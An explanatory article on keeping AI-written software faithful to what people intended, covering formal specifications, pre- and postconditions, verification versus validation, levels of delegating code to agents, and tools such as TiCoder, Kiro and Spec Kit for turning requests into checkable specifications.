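# Preserving human intent when AI writes the software: specification, verification and the loss of direct control

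## Intent, specification, verification and validation

Preserving human intent in AI-written software means making sure that a program does what the person who asked for it wanted, when an AI system wrote the program and no person has read all of it. The concern predates AI-written software. In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare argued in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* that the most important property of a program is whether it "accomplishes the intentions of ...". For decades afterward, a person still had to write every line and could usually explain it.

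Coding agents (AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input) remove that person. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two expert roundtables whose participants said that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with limited scrutiny. This is the impression of a few dozen specialists, not a measurement, but where it is true, written specifications, tests and proofs have to preserve human intent instead. Software engineers had terms for all of these long before coding agents existed, but they use several of them inconsistently.

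### Where meaning gets lost

*Intent* is what the person wants the software to do, including what they have not said. The *request* is the natural-language statement they give the agent. A *specification* states what the program must do and leaves how it does it to the code. A specification is *formal* if a machine can check it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a person means and what the program does.

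Lahiri gives the example of a one-line request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical language model writes code that keeps one copy. The code runs and looks sensible, but it is wrong for anyone who wanted the repeated numbers dropped entirely.

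In that case the meaning was lost between intent and request, because the sentence did not record a choice that the person may not have noticed. More can be lost between request and specification, because whoever writes the specification, human or model, has to interpret the request and can pick the wrong reading or write down only part of the right one. Some requests are almost impossible to turn into a specification. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, reprints a 1961 complaint by the engineer W. A. Hosier about requirements like "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it", which no program could be shown to meet. Losses between specification and code are ordinary bugs.

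An agent can also skip the specification and write code directly from the request. If the output is wrong, users can't tell from the output alone whether the agent misread the request or introduced a bug, because there is no specification to compare with the request and the code.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A common form for the formal specification of a single function goes back to Hoare's paper. A *precondition* states what must hold of the inputs before the program runs, and a *postcondition* states what must hold of the result afterwards, usually in relation to the inputs. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a study of how well language models write postconditions, gives the example of a function that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every number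 in it. The postcondition needs both parts. Without the second, a function that returns the first number in the list would satisfy it, and without the first, a function that returns the maximum plus one would satisfy it.

Write P for the precondition, C for the code and Q for the postcondition. The code meets the specification when

`for all x, if P(x) and y = C(x), then Q(x, y)`

In words: take any input x that the precondition allows, run the code to get y, and the postcondition holds of the pair. (Hoare wrote P {Q} R, with Q standing for the program, which can trip up anyone who goes back to the original.)

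For an empty list P is false, so the formula holds even if the function crashes or returns 7. Somebody else has to make sure that no other part of the software calls the function with an empty list. The formula also covers only a y that the code returns. Hoare pointed out that this leaves open whether the program finishes. A program that loops forever meets every postcondition, so termination needs a separate proof. Hoare added that the guarantee depends on the compiler and the hardware behaving as the proof assumes.

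A postcondition describes a correct answer without computing one. *AuXSpec* (2026), a system for writing specifications automatically, instructs its model to ignore any expression that computes the result and check whether what remains still separates a correct result from a wrong one. A specification that copies the code's method risks copying its mistakes too. However, Leonardo de Moura notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that a slow program that is obviously right can serve as the specification for a fast one. The AI writes the fast version and proves that the two always agree. The distinction between what a program should do and how it does it is therefore less strict than the definitions suggest, and it may be more useful to ask whether the person can see that the specification is right.

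### Checking the code, checking the specification

*Verification* checks that the code meets its specification. *Validation* checks that the specification, or the finished software, is what the person wanted. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits Barry Boehm with the usual way to remember the difference: in verification you ask "am I building the product right?" and in validation you ask "am I building the right product?" Teaching slides from Harvey Mudd College warn that some people use "verification" loosely to mean testing, or even validation.

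Only verification can be reduced to a mechanical problem. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, observes that no algorithm can establish that a formal specification matches what the user meant, because the user's intent is informal. Software can present the user with good questions, but only the user can answer them authoritatively.

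Verification varies a lot in strength. A *test* runs the code on a chosen input and checks the output, for example that [3, 9, 4] gives 9. Any set of tests covers finitely many inputs. Hoare described programmers trying a reasonably wide variety of cases and then believing that the program will always work. But a list of just ten 32-bit integers can take 2³²⁰ values, roughly 10⁹⁶, which is far too many to test.

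A *runtime check* puts the postcondition inside the program, which then evaluates it on every execution. This covers every input the program receives, including ones that no tester thought of. The check slows the program, and it catches an error only when it happens, by which time the software may be in the middle of something important.

A *proof* covers all allowed inputs at once by reasoning about the code instead of running it. Suppose the largest-number function reads the list one number at a time and stores the largest so far. After the first step, the stored number is in the part of the list already read and is at least as large as everything in that part. Each further step keeps this true, whether or not the function replaces the stored number. At the end of the list, the part already read is the whole list, so the postcondition holds for lists of any length. A *verifier* is a program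 that tries to prove that code meets a formal specification on every allowed input.

Much of the research on AI-written code relies on a handful of systems for this:

- Dafny is a programming language with built-in specifications and a verifier that checks them without running the program.
- Verus, the system behind the test environment *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), lets programmers attach specifications and proofs to code in Rust, a mainstream programming language.
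- Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant: a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step.

Dafny and Verus rely on automatic solvers for most of the proving. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a set of programming tasks in Lean, describes those solvers as black boxes that can make proofs brittle and hard to debug. Lean requires explicit steps, which take more work but show a model where its proof failed.

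### Sorting a list into nothing

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in which verification succeeds and validation fails. The request is to sort a list. The specification requires only that the output y be in increasing order, meaning that y[i] ≤ y[j] for any two positions i < j. It has no precondition, since any list is a valid input.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this postcondition. An output violates it only if two of its numbers are in the wrong order, and an empty list has no numbers. A verifier can therefore correctly prove that Q(x, y) holds for every x, even though the person who wanted their list sorted gets an empty one.

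The repair is to require that the output contain the same items as the input, but the wording matters. An empty list still satisfies "every item in the output comes from the input", and a program that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] satisfies "the output has the same set of values". The specification should require each value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. If the items are customer records sorted by surname, the person may also expect customers who share a surname to stay in their earlier order, but neither the request nor the repaired specification includes that requirement.

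The verifier made no mistake here, because it was never given the request. Amster and colleagues' test set includes 182 Dafny examples that pass verification even though the specification and the English requirement disagree. Only examples that passed were included, so the figure does not indicate how often this happens in real projects. The examples do establish that a pass cannot rule the problem out. Lahiri notes that a Dafny specification can even consist of the postcondition "true", which every program meets. A pass can also mislead when a model is shown faulty code and writes a specification that describes the fault. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this problem in detail in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*

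De Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in it, writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs. That seems right about inputs but wrong about intent, as de Moura's own showcase illustrates. An AI agent converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing returns the original data, for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes. This is a strong result, but a "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, which doesn't require the data to get smaller. The theorem was not the only evidence, since the converted library had also passed zlib's existing tests.

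### Sound and complete specifications

A specification is *sound* if it accepts all the behaviour the person would accept, and *complete* if it rejects all the behaviour the person would reject. Specifying sorting only as "in increasing order" is sound, because it accepts every correctly sorted list, but incomplete, because it also accepts wrong outputs. Requiring strictly increasing order and the right number of each item would be unsound, because it would reject [1, 2, 2], the correct answer for [2, 1, 2].

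A specification can easily be incomplete, even for a textbook problem. Lahiri offers a postcondition for the reading of "remove duplicates" that gives [1, 3, 4]. It has two requirements: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This postcondition correctly rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], but it also accepts [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4]. Researchers can estimate such gaps by altering correct outputs and counting how many altered outputs a specification rejects.

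Preconditions can also be too narrow or too wide. One task in *VERINA* is to remove the element at position k from an array, counting positions from 0. For an array of five elements, the right precondition is k < 5. With k < 4, a program that mishandles the last position still passes, so the specification is incomplete. With k < 6, the specification is unsound, because it requires a result for position 5, where there is nothing to remove, and so rejects correct programs. Ye and colleagues discuss both errors but swap the labels, calling the narrow precondition unsound and the wide one incomplete.

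Their usage is closer to that of logicians, who apply the words to systems of proof. Anyone moving between these literatures has to check which sense is in play:

| Who is speaking, and of what | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri, of specifications | Accepts all correct behaviour | Rejects all incorrect behaviour |
| Ye and colleagues, of specifications | Accepts only correct programs | Accepts all correct programs |
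| Logicians, of proof systems and verifiers | Proves only what is true | Can prove everything that is true |

A verifier is sound if it never passes code that breaks its specification. Lahiri uses the word differently for specifications, calling one sound if it never rejects code that the person would be happy with.

A specification is *faithful* if it means the same as the request it came from. Wang and colleagues describe this as allowing exactly the behaviour that the requirement allows. A specification that is faithful to a careless request can still miss the intent.

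Anyone who read the faulty sorting program would see the fault in seconds, because its whole body is an instruction to return an empty list. A reader of code does some verification and some validation at once, by comparing the program with their own idea of what it is for, which need not be written down. Without a reader, verification and validation both need some other basis. Roychoudhury and colleagues expect judging whether specifications capture intent to become the defining human skill, but that leaves open what the judgement should rest on and what evidence would show that unread code does what the person wanted.

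## What is lost when nobody reads the code

Programmers have gradually stopped reading code. GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, suggested the next line or two, and the programmer looked at each suggestion before accepting it. Some teams now give agents a specification and ship the resulting software without opening any files. Dan Shapiro's *The Five Levels* describes dozens of companies moving through the same tiers between those two practices. Shapiro numbers the tiers after the levels of driving automation that NHTSA, the US road safety agency, created in 2013.

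### Six levels of delegation

*The Five Levels* describes six levels because it counts from 0. The middle column below follows Simon Willison's summary of it. The right-hand column is an inference about which human check disappears at each step.

| Level | What the person does | Check that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Spicy autocomplete | Writes the program and accepts or rejects each suggestion | None |
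| 1. Coding intern | Hands over unimportant snippets and reviews all of them | Deciding what a line should do before seeing it, for the snippets |
| 2. Junior developer | Works alongside the model and reviews every line | The same, now for code that matters |
| 3. Developer | Reviews code full time while AI writes most of it | Building the program, and so knowing how its parts fit together |
| 4. Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, and manages agents | Reading the code |
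| 5. Dark software factory | Supplies specifications | Overseeing the work between specification and finished software |

Something is lost even at levels 1 and 2, though it is easy to overlook because the person still reads everything. A programmer using line completion has already decided roughly what the next line should do, so a suggestion that does something else stands out. Someone reviewing finished code has to work out what it does and then whether anybody wanted that. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, machine-generated code is even harder to understand than another person's, and reviewing it soon uses up all the time the AI saved.

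At level 4, the work continues whether or not the person reads the code, though they can still open a file or catch a bad plan before the agents act on it. Shapiro compares level 5 to a robot factory that runs with the lights off and calls it "a black box that turns specs into software".

Shapiro knows a handful of people who work this way, in teams of fewer than five. Willison, a software developer, talked to one team whose members never look at the code. The humans design a system in which agents put much of their effort into testing, simulating related systems and running demonstrations. Willison found the results very convincing and notes that some members had over 20 years' experience with systems that had to be highly reliable. The team was still working in secret, though, so this is only his impression. StrongDM, a software company, has also made not looking at the code a written rule.

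### How far this has gone

Delegation at the higher levels depends on agents that can finish long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a *time horizon*, the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

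Estimates of how fast AI time horizons double are more reliable than estimates of their length in hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives one model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In a reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

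A bigger limitation, for the question of intent, is that the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where somebody had already decided what would count as success and written it down. Models do worse when nobody has done this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its models did less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. One of several possible reasons is that real tasks leave more unsaid.

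Nobody seems to have counted how much code ships unread, and the available surveys mostly measure adoption. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a study that found verification "has not kept pace with that shift". *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that only 30% of development teams have full governance in place. That figure doesn't measure how many teams read their code, because a team may read every line without full governance or leave code unread despite having it.

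Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new production code, up from 50% the previous autumn (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). Google's engineers approved that code, but they could have done so without reading all of it. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports that the typical engineer at the AI company Anthropic merged about eight times as much code per day into the shared program in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These engineers type much less than they did, so they have more time to read. But even if reviewing used to take a quarter of their day and now took all of it, each line would get only half as much time as before. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, says that nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

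Most companies are probably far from this. Van Eyck (2026), in *Agentic Engineering Weekly for October 2–10, 2026*, summarises industry reports in which agents at the leading companies open more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) than humans do, while the median company spends twelve dollars on an AI seat.

### Choices the request leaves open

Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks an agent to let guests cancel their bookings online. The request doesn't say how late a guest can cancel, or whether they get all their money back. If there is a deadline, someone has to decide whether it is measured from midnight or check-in, and in whose time zone. The room could go back on sale at once, or only after staff have seen the cancellation. A guest with two rooms may want to cancel only one.

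An agent can make sensible choices about all of these without mentioning any of them. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, compares an agent to a competent subcontractor who doesn't know the business and fills every gap in the specification by guessing. An agent might stop refunds 24 hours before arrival when the owner would have wanted 48. If the owner tests the new page by cancelling a booking for next month, the refund arrives and everything looks right.

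The finished software does not show which choices a person made. The number 24 looks the same in the code whether the owner asked for it or the agent picked it, and the reason may not be written down anywhere. A programmer typing that number would have had an obvious chance to ask the owner about it, and so would a careful reader of the code. Reading the code helps less with noticing what is missing, such as an email that nobody thought to send to the front desk.

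Longer tasks contain more of these choices, and small error rates add up. If an agent settles each of n open choices as the person wanted with probability p, and the choices are independent, then

`P(all n choices are as wanted) = pⁿ`

With p = 0.99 and 100 choices, the probability of getting every choice right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 500 choices it is under 0.01. It drops below one half at 69 choices. For a 90% chance of getting all 100 right, the agent would need an error rate of at most about one in 950 choices.

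The 99% is only an illustration, but how the result changes with task length matters more than the starting value. Suppose an hour of a person's work leaves four choices open. The agent then gets a one-hour task entirely right with probability 0.96. A 27-hour task would leave 108 choices open, and the probability would fall to 0.34. To get back to 0.96, the agent would have to cut its error rate per choice by a factor of 27. If the tasks people hand over lengthen as fast as horizons grow, the error rate per choice has to halve every 3.6 months to keep the finished result equally likely to be right.

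### What independence hides

Real choices are not independent. An agent that misunderstands how the hotel treats time zones will get every deadline and reminder wrong. Suppose the 100 choices fall into ten groups of ten, and each group is either all right or all wrong. The probability that everything is right rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The average is still one wrong choice per project, but most projects now have none and the rest have at least ten.

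A 99% chance of getting each choice correct does not determine the probability of getting them all correct. If the choices were always either all correct or all wrong, that probability would be 0.99. If every project had exactly one error, in a random place, it would be 0, even though each choice would still be correct 99% of the time. So 0.37 is best taken as a warning about how errors can accumulate over many choices. The calculation also gives every choice equal importance, when the owner may care a great deal about refunds and not about the wording of the confirmation email.

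Clarifying questions can raise the probability of a perfect result, but how much depends on whether the agent asks the right ones. If each of 100 choices has a 1% chance of going wrong, getting reliable answers on ten of them raises that probability only from 0.37 to 0.40. Now suppose the agent is 99.9% reliable on 98 of the choices and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other two right. Its average accuracy is almost the same, about 98.9%, but the probability of a perfect result is 0.23. Asking about those two choices raises it to 0.91.

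The second case seems closer to real requests, where most gaps have an obvious answer and a few don't. The agent would then need to ask only a few questions, provided it can tell which choices could go either way. An agent that treats 24 hours as the obvious answer won't ask about it. Some owners also won't know what they want until they see it, and an owner who gets forty questions may start agreeing to whatever the agent suggests.

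### Martin stops reading

Robert C. Martin wrote *Clean Code*, which taught many developers to write code for other people to read. On 23 July 2026 he posted on X that his current strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents", which he described as the only way to benefit from their productivity. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the post in full.

Martin surrounded the agents with "extreme constraints" instead of reading their code. These included unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and Gherkin tests, which give examples of expected behaviour in structured English. He also measured test coverage (how much of the code the tests run) and used mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code to check whether the tests detect them. He reported very high confidence in the code that met these constraints.

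These constraints are good at catching bugs but weaker on open choices, because an agent that writes both the code and the tests can build the same guess into both. At the hotel, an agent that assumed 24 hours would also write a test for 24 hours. The code would pass that test, and the test would pass mutation testing, because changing the number to 25 would make it fail. To catch the mistake, the owner would have to supply one of the Gherkin examples or manual checks.

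By mid-September Martin had partly retreated, giving up his harness, the set of constraints. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes a later post in which Martin says that agents had improved so much that "the need for my harness was obviated". Seemann calls this walking back, but neither Fowler nor Seemann reports that Martin went back to reading code. If he didn't, he now checks less than he did in July.

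That may be reasonable for bugs, but it is less convincing for intent. A better agent will guess better, but it can't know that the hotel's contract with a travel agency requires 48 hours unless someone tells it or it can find out. The evidence is also thin. Fowler finds Martin's posts "frustratingly light on detail", and Martin reported confidence rather than defect counts in his July post.

Bouchery doesn't read agents' code either but, after a few months on a real project, reached a different conclusion, that confidence comes from the specification and the tests derived from it. Bouchery's agents write those tests in natural language before they write the code, then turn them into a script that runs without the language model. Bouchery still uses coding rules to keep the code readable in case someone has to read it.

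Defenders of leaving code unread can fairly point out that reading never caught everything. Seemann first responded to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then noted that programmers have always misread their own code. On this view, unread code only has to be better than code that people wrote and reviewed, much as a self-driving car only has to be safer than a human driver. Seemann says nothing inherent prevents this, but he does not claim it has happened yet. He expects courts to keep holding people responsible.

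Reading code also did more than catch bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects, while the rest did things like share context and suggest better approaches. An automated reviewer does not replace this, even if it finds more bugs than a person. Osmani thinks every industry will eventually stop reading most of its code, sooner where unread work is easier to check and the failures that checks miss are easier to undo. By that standard, it makes sense for a hotel to stop reading the code for its photo gallery well before the code that processes its guests' payments.

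### The comparison with compilers

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. Programmers once inspected those instructions, but for decades, according to the O'Reilly article, only a few specialists have needed to. The same could happen with AI-written code, with people working on the request or the specification and rarely needing to read the code itself.

Osmani objects that nobody can certify an AI model the way they certified older code generators, because it doesn't reliably give the same answer twice. This difference matters in practice, but it probably isn't the main one. A model that always gave the same answer would still have to guess the hotel's refund deadline. And different code on every run would do no harm if a verifier proved each version correct against the right specification.

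The more basic difference is that a compiler's input has a defined meaning and a request does not. A programming language's definition specifies what each statement does, so if a compiled program does something else, anyone can use the definition to show that the compiler is wrong. Language definitions do have gaps. The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, and compilers have surprised programmers in how they handle them. But programmers can look up where those gaps are, whereas they have nowhere to look up what a request like "let guests cancel their bookings online" leaves undefined.

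People have always built software from vague requests, and the results were usually good enough. The hotel owner never read the code when a human programmer wrote it, so in that respect little has changed. But the owner relied on a programmer who had read the code, could ask what the owner meant and could later explain why the deadline was 24 hours. A compiler never had to do any of that, because the programmer had settled those questions before running it.

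Programmers who stopped reading a compiler's output still read the source code line by line. The comparison with compilers therefore supports no longer reading the code only if people can read something else that determines what the program must do. A one-line request doesn't do that, but a formal specification could. If a verifier checked an agent's code against that specification, the agent would be doing something close to a compiler's job. All the guessing about refunds and time zones would then happen earlier, when someone turns the request into the specification.

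## Turning a request into a specification

The request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] has two readings, which give [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri settles the question in favour of [1, 3, 4] with a postcondition that fits in two lines of Python:

```
assert all(items.count(n) == 1 for n in result)
assert all(n in result or items.count(n) > 1 for n in items)
```

The first line rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] because 2 occurs twice in the input, and the second rejects an empty list. Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for turning a request into checkable statements like these.

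*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) reports two postconditions that GPT-4 wrote for this request, one for each reading. One requires the input and the result to contain the same number of distinct values, so a function that returns its input unchanged passes. The other is the first line above on its own, so a function that always returns an empty list passes. Both are poor specifications of the whole function, but either is enough to tell [1, 2, 3, 4] from [1, 3, 4].

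Someone still has to choose. A programmer can compare two lines of Python, but many people would find it easier to decide whether the output [1, 3, 4] is the answer they wanted.

### Asking about outputs

TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, turns the choice into questions about outputs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

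1. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs for the request and a batch of tests, each with an input and a guess at the right output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which programs pass.
3. It picks the test that splits the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the output is right.
4. The user answers yes, no, or that the function need not handle this input. In one version, a user who answers no also supplies the right output.
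5. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree with the answer and returns to step 3, until it runs out of tests or reaches a set number of questions.

The user gets the surviving programs, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass, and a set of approved tests that can also check later versions.

If a programs pass a test and b programs fail it, the test's score is

`min(a, b) / max(a, b)`

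Suppose the model writes ten programs for the duplicates request. Six keep one copy of each number and four drop repeated numbers entirely. All ten pass a test on [5, 6, 7], so that test scores 0. Six pass and four fail a test that expects [1, 2, 3, 4] from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], so it scores 0.67, and TiCoder asks the user whether that output is right. The user answers no, and TiCoder discards the six programs that passed. If one of the remaining four sorts its output, the next question could be whether [4, 1, 1, 3] should give [4, 3], and the user may not have thought about order until then.

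An even split removes half the programs whatever the answer, so seven perfect questions could single out one program from 100. Not all questions are that useful. For a function called zero_count, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, and TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores a test. But the benchmark's own solution also crashed on an empty list, so the right answer was that the function need not handle it, and TiCoder discarded nothing. (The answer still has some value, since it amounts to a precondition.)

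### What the study found

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, a mix of Microsoft staff and PhD students, although Lahiri's article calls them all professional developers. Each participant did three small tasks, such as finding the smallest missing number in a sorted list. For each task, the researchers assembled four faulty programs from GPT-3.5 and one correct program. Participants had to find the correct one or report that there was none.

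Participants were right 40% of the time when they saw all five programs, and 84% of the time when they first judged two test outputs and TiCoder removed the programs that didn't match their judgments. They also reported much less mental effort, and the time they took did not change significantly.

Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to choose from. The researchers picked tests that would leave three or four of the five programs, which raises the chance of a correct blind guess from 20% to between 25% and 33%. That is far too little to explain a rise to 84%. In ordinary use, though, the tests might not catch any of the faulty programs.

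Participants did worse when they had to supply the outputs themselves. They were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no questions. Everyone who saw 0 offered as the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6] agreed with it, but half of those who had to fill in the number wrote 3. After a mistake like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of yes-or-no questions, since the people who agreed with 0 might have agreed with 3 as well.

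The researchers also ran larger tests with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On one set of short Python tasks, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67% to 82% after one yes-or-no question and to 84% after five. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which introduced TiCoder, found that the system needed fewer than two questions on average to reach a test the user would accept. Current models solve nearly all such tasks without help, so these figures are a poor guide to how many bugs TiCoder would prevent today.

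TiCoder's most serious limit is that it relies on disagreement among the candidate programs to choose tests. If all ten programs keep one copy of each number, the test on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] scores 0, the same as the uninformative test on [5, 6, 7], and TiCoder may never show it to a user who wanted [1, 3, 4]. The problem could get worse as models improve, if better models agree more often on the most popular reading of a request. Drawing candidates from several models might help, as might showing the user one or two outputs on which all the candidates agree.

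### Sampling readings instead of programs

Writing many candidate programs also becomes expensive as tasks grow. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, samples readings of the requirements instead, before any code exists. As Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains, a language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent. Kiro then measures how spread out the groups are, using entropy. In the standard definition, if a share pᵢ of the translations falls into group i, the entropy is

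`H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ`

Ten identical translations give an entropy of 0, a six–four split gives 0.97, and ten different translations give 3.32. When entropy is low, Kiro accepts the majority reading. When it is very high, Kiro rejects the translation and the requirement needs rewriting. In between, Kiro shows the user a question about the two most common readings. For the requirement to "remove the record" of a property, the question is whether to delete the record entirely or hide it from users and keep it for audit.

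The solver can also find requirements that contradict each other. In Kiro's example of an ordering system, one rule requires the system to fulfil any submitted order that is in stock, and another forbids it from fulfilling an order that is cancelled and refunded. Each rule seems sensible, but they conflict when a customer resubmits a cancelled order.

By Kiro's own account, the weak point is knowledge that nobody writes down, such as that customers can't cancel an order before submitting it. Without that fact, the solver reports problems in situations that can't happen. Like TiCoder, Kiro's method also misses an error that every translation shares. If the user wanted deleted records to be recoverable but every translation deletes them permanently, the entropy is 0 and the user gets no question.

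### Choosing a form

Once the person has settled on a reading, somebody has to write it down. Suppose the hotel owner decides on a full refund up to 48 hours before check-in and nothing after that. The rule could take any of these forms:

| Form | The refund rule | Who can read it | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-language file | WHEN a guest cancels at least 48 hours before check-in, THE system SHALL refund the full price | Anyone | The task is large or vague, and mistakes are easy to undo |
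| Test | A guest who cancels 47 hours before check-in gets no refund | Anyone, if the data are simple | A few examples settle the open choices |
| Code contract | `refund == (price if hours_left >= 48 else 0)`, checked at every cancellation | Programmers | A rule must hold for inputs that nobody has listed |
| Logical contract | The same condition for all bookings and times, proved before release | Specialists | Failure would be serious and the code is fairly self-contained |
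| Domain-specific language | `full_refund until 48h before check_in`, from which a tool generates the code | People who know the domain, with some practice | Many programs of the same kind are needed |

Lahiri treats the last four as a range and notes that they work well together. Natural-language files fall outside the range because a machine has to interpret them before it can check code against them.

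Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and found that most tool users who explained their choice wrote specifications for large features and skipped them for small changes. A few decided by how serious a failure would be instead, which seems better. By that measure, the one-line refund rule deserves a contract, and a few sentences are enough for the hotel's photo gallery, even though it may be much larger.

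### Natural-language files

GitHub's Spec Kit leads an agent through four stages (specify, plan, list the tasks, implement), each producing a text file that feeds the next. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) argues that agents resemble "literal-minded pair programmers" and need unambiguous instructions. According to Kiro's *Concepts*, Kiro writes separate files for requirements, design and tasks. Its requirements follow EARS, a notation with fixed sentence patterns such as WHEN … SHALL for ordinary events and IF … THEN for errors.

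Specification files can hold anything people can put into words, including reasons and things the software should not do. Agarwal and colleagues found them in about 85,000 public code repositories, with nearly all of the files first added in 2025 or later.

Specifications take more money and time than they seem to. One team in the study reported that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) puts Spec Kit's output at roughly eight files per specification. Someone also has to read all this, and most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of specifications or had another agent read them. The researchers estimate that 78% of the specifications in 266 active repositories contained details of how to build the software,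 such as function names, which Spec Kit's own instructions advise against including. These details give the hotel owner more to read but no information about refunds.

Most participants thought specifications made agents more reliable, but couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. After months of use, one team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from working out what you want before handing over the task. One participant reads each draft asking "is that what I want?", a simple form of validation. If the researchers are right, writing a specification would help even if the agent never saw it, and they propose an experiment to test this.

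An agent can also misread the file or ignore it. *From Prompt to Process* (2026) identifies dependence on the agent's interpretation as Spec Kit's biggest weakness. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) distinguishes instructions an agent is supposed to follow from mechanisms it cannot bypass. A text file is an instruction until someone turns it into a check, but it can still expose many defects if a team goes over it often enough. The same paper describes a project in which Claudino and colleagues refined a specification in 14 rounds and then checked the code against it in 17 more. These audits led to 201 fixes before a human ran the program.

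### Tests and properties

The test that remove_duplicates([1, 2, 3, 2, 4]) returns [1, 3, 4] takes seconds to write, and almost anyone can see whether it is right. A test like this covers one input, so it is most useful when it checks a choice the agent could get wrong. For the refund rule, testing a cancellation at exactly 48 hours is more useful than testing a cancellation a month ahead.

A *property-based test* states a general rule and lets a tool look for inputs that break it. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* gives the example of a car sales site, where any car that any user adds to their favourites must appear in that user's list. The tool tries hundreds of random users and cars. If it finds a failure, it shrinks the input to the smallest one that still fails, so that a programmer can see the cause. Writing a general rule takes more thought than writing an example, and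 some requirements don't suit this kind of test, especially those that depend on outside services.

Properties can also omit an obvious requirement. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based tests over ordinary ones and illustrates them with a sorting function, but its property checks only that the result is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Both of the ordinary tests the article includes for contrast would catch this error, because each states the full expected output for one list. A few example tests are therefore worth keeping alongside any property.

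### Contracts in the code

A code contract is a condition, such as a precondition or postcondition, that is checked at runtime. By 2023, language models could write useful contracts. Endres and colleagues gave GPT-4 and a smaller model programmers' comments on 840 Java functions from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in widely used software, and asked for postconditions. Some prompts also included the faulty code. The resulting postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs tested, about one in eight.

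One of these bugs was in a function that wraps text. The comment above the function described its `width` parameter as the number of characters per line, but some lines came out longer. GPT-4 turned the comment into a condition that no line exceed the width, and the faulty code failed it. The intent was already in the comment, but nothing had checked the code against it.

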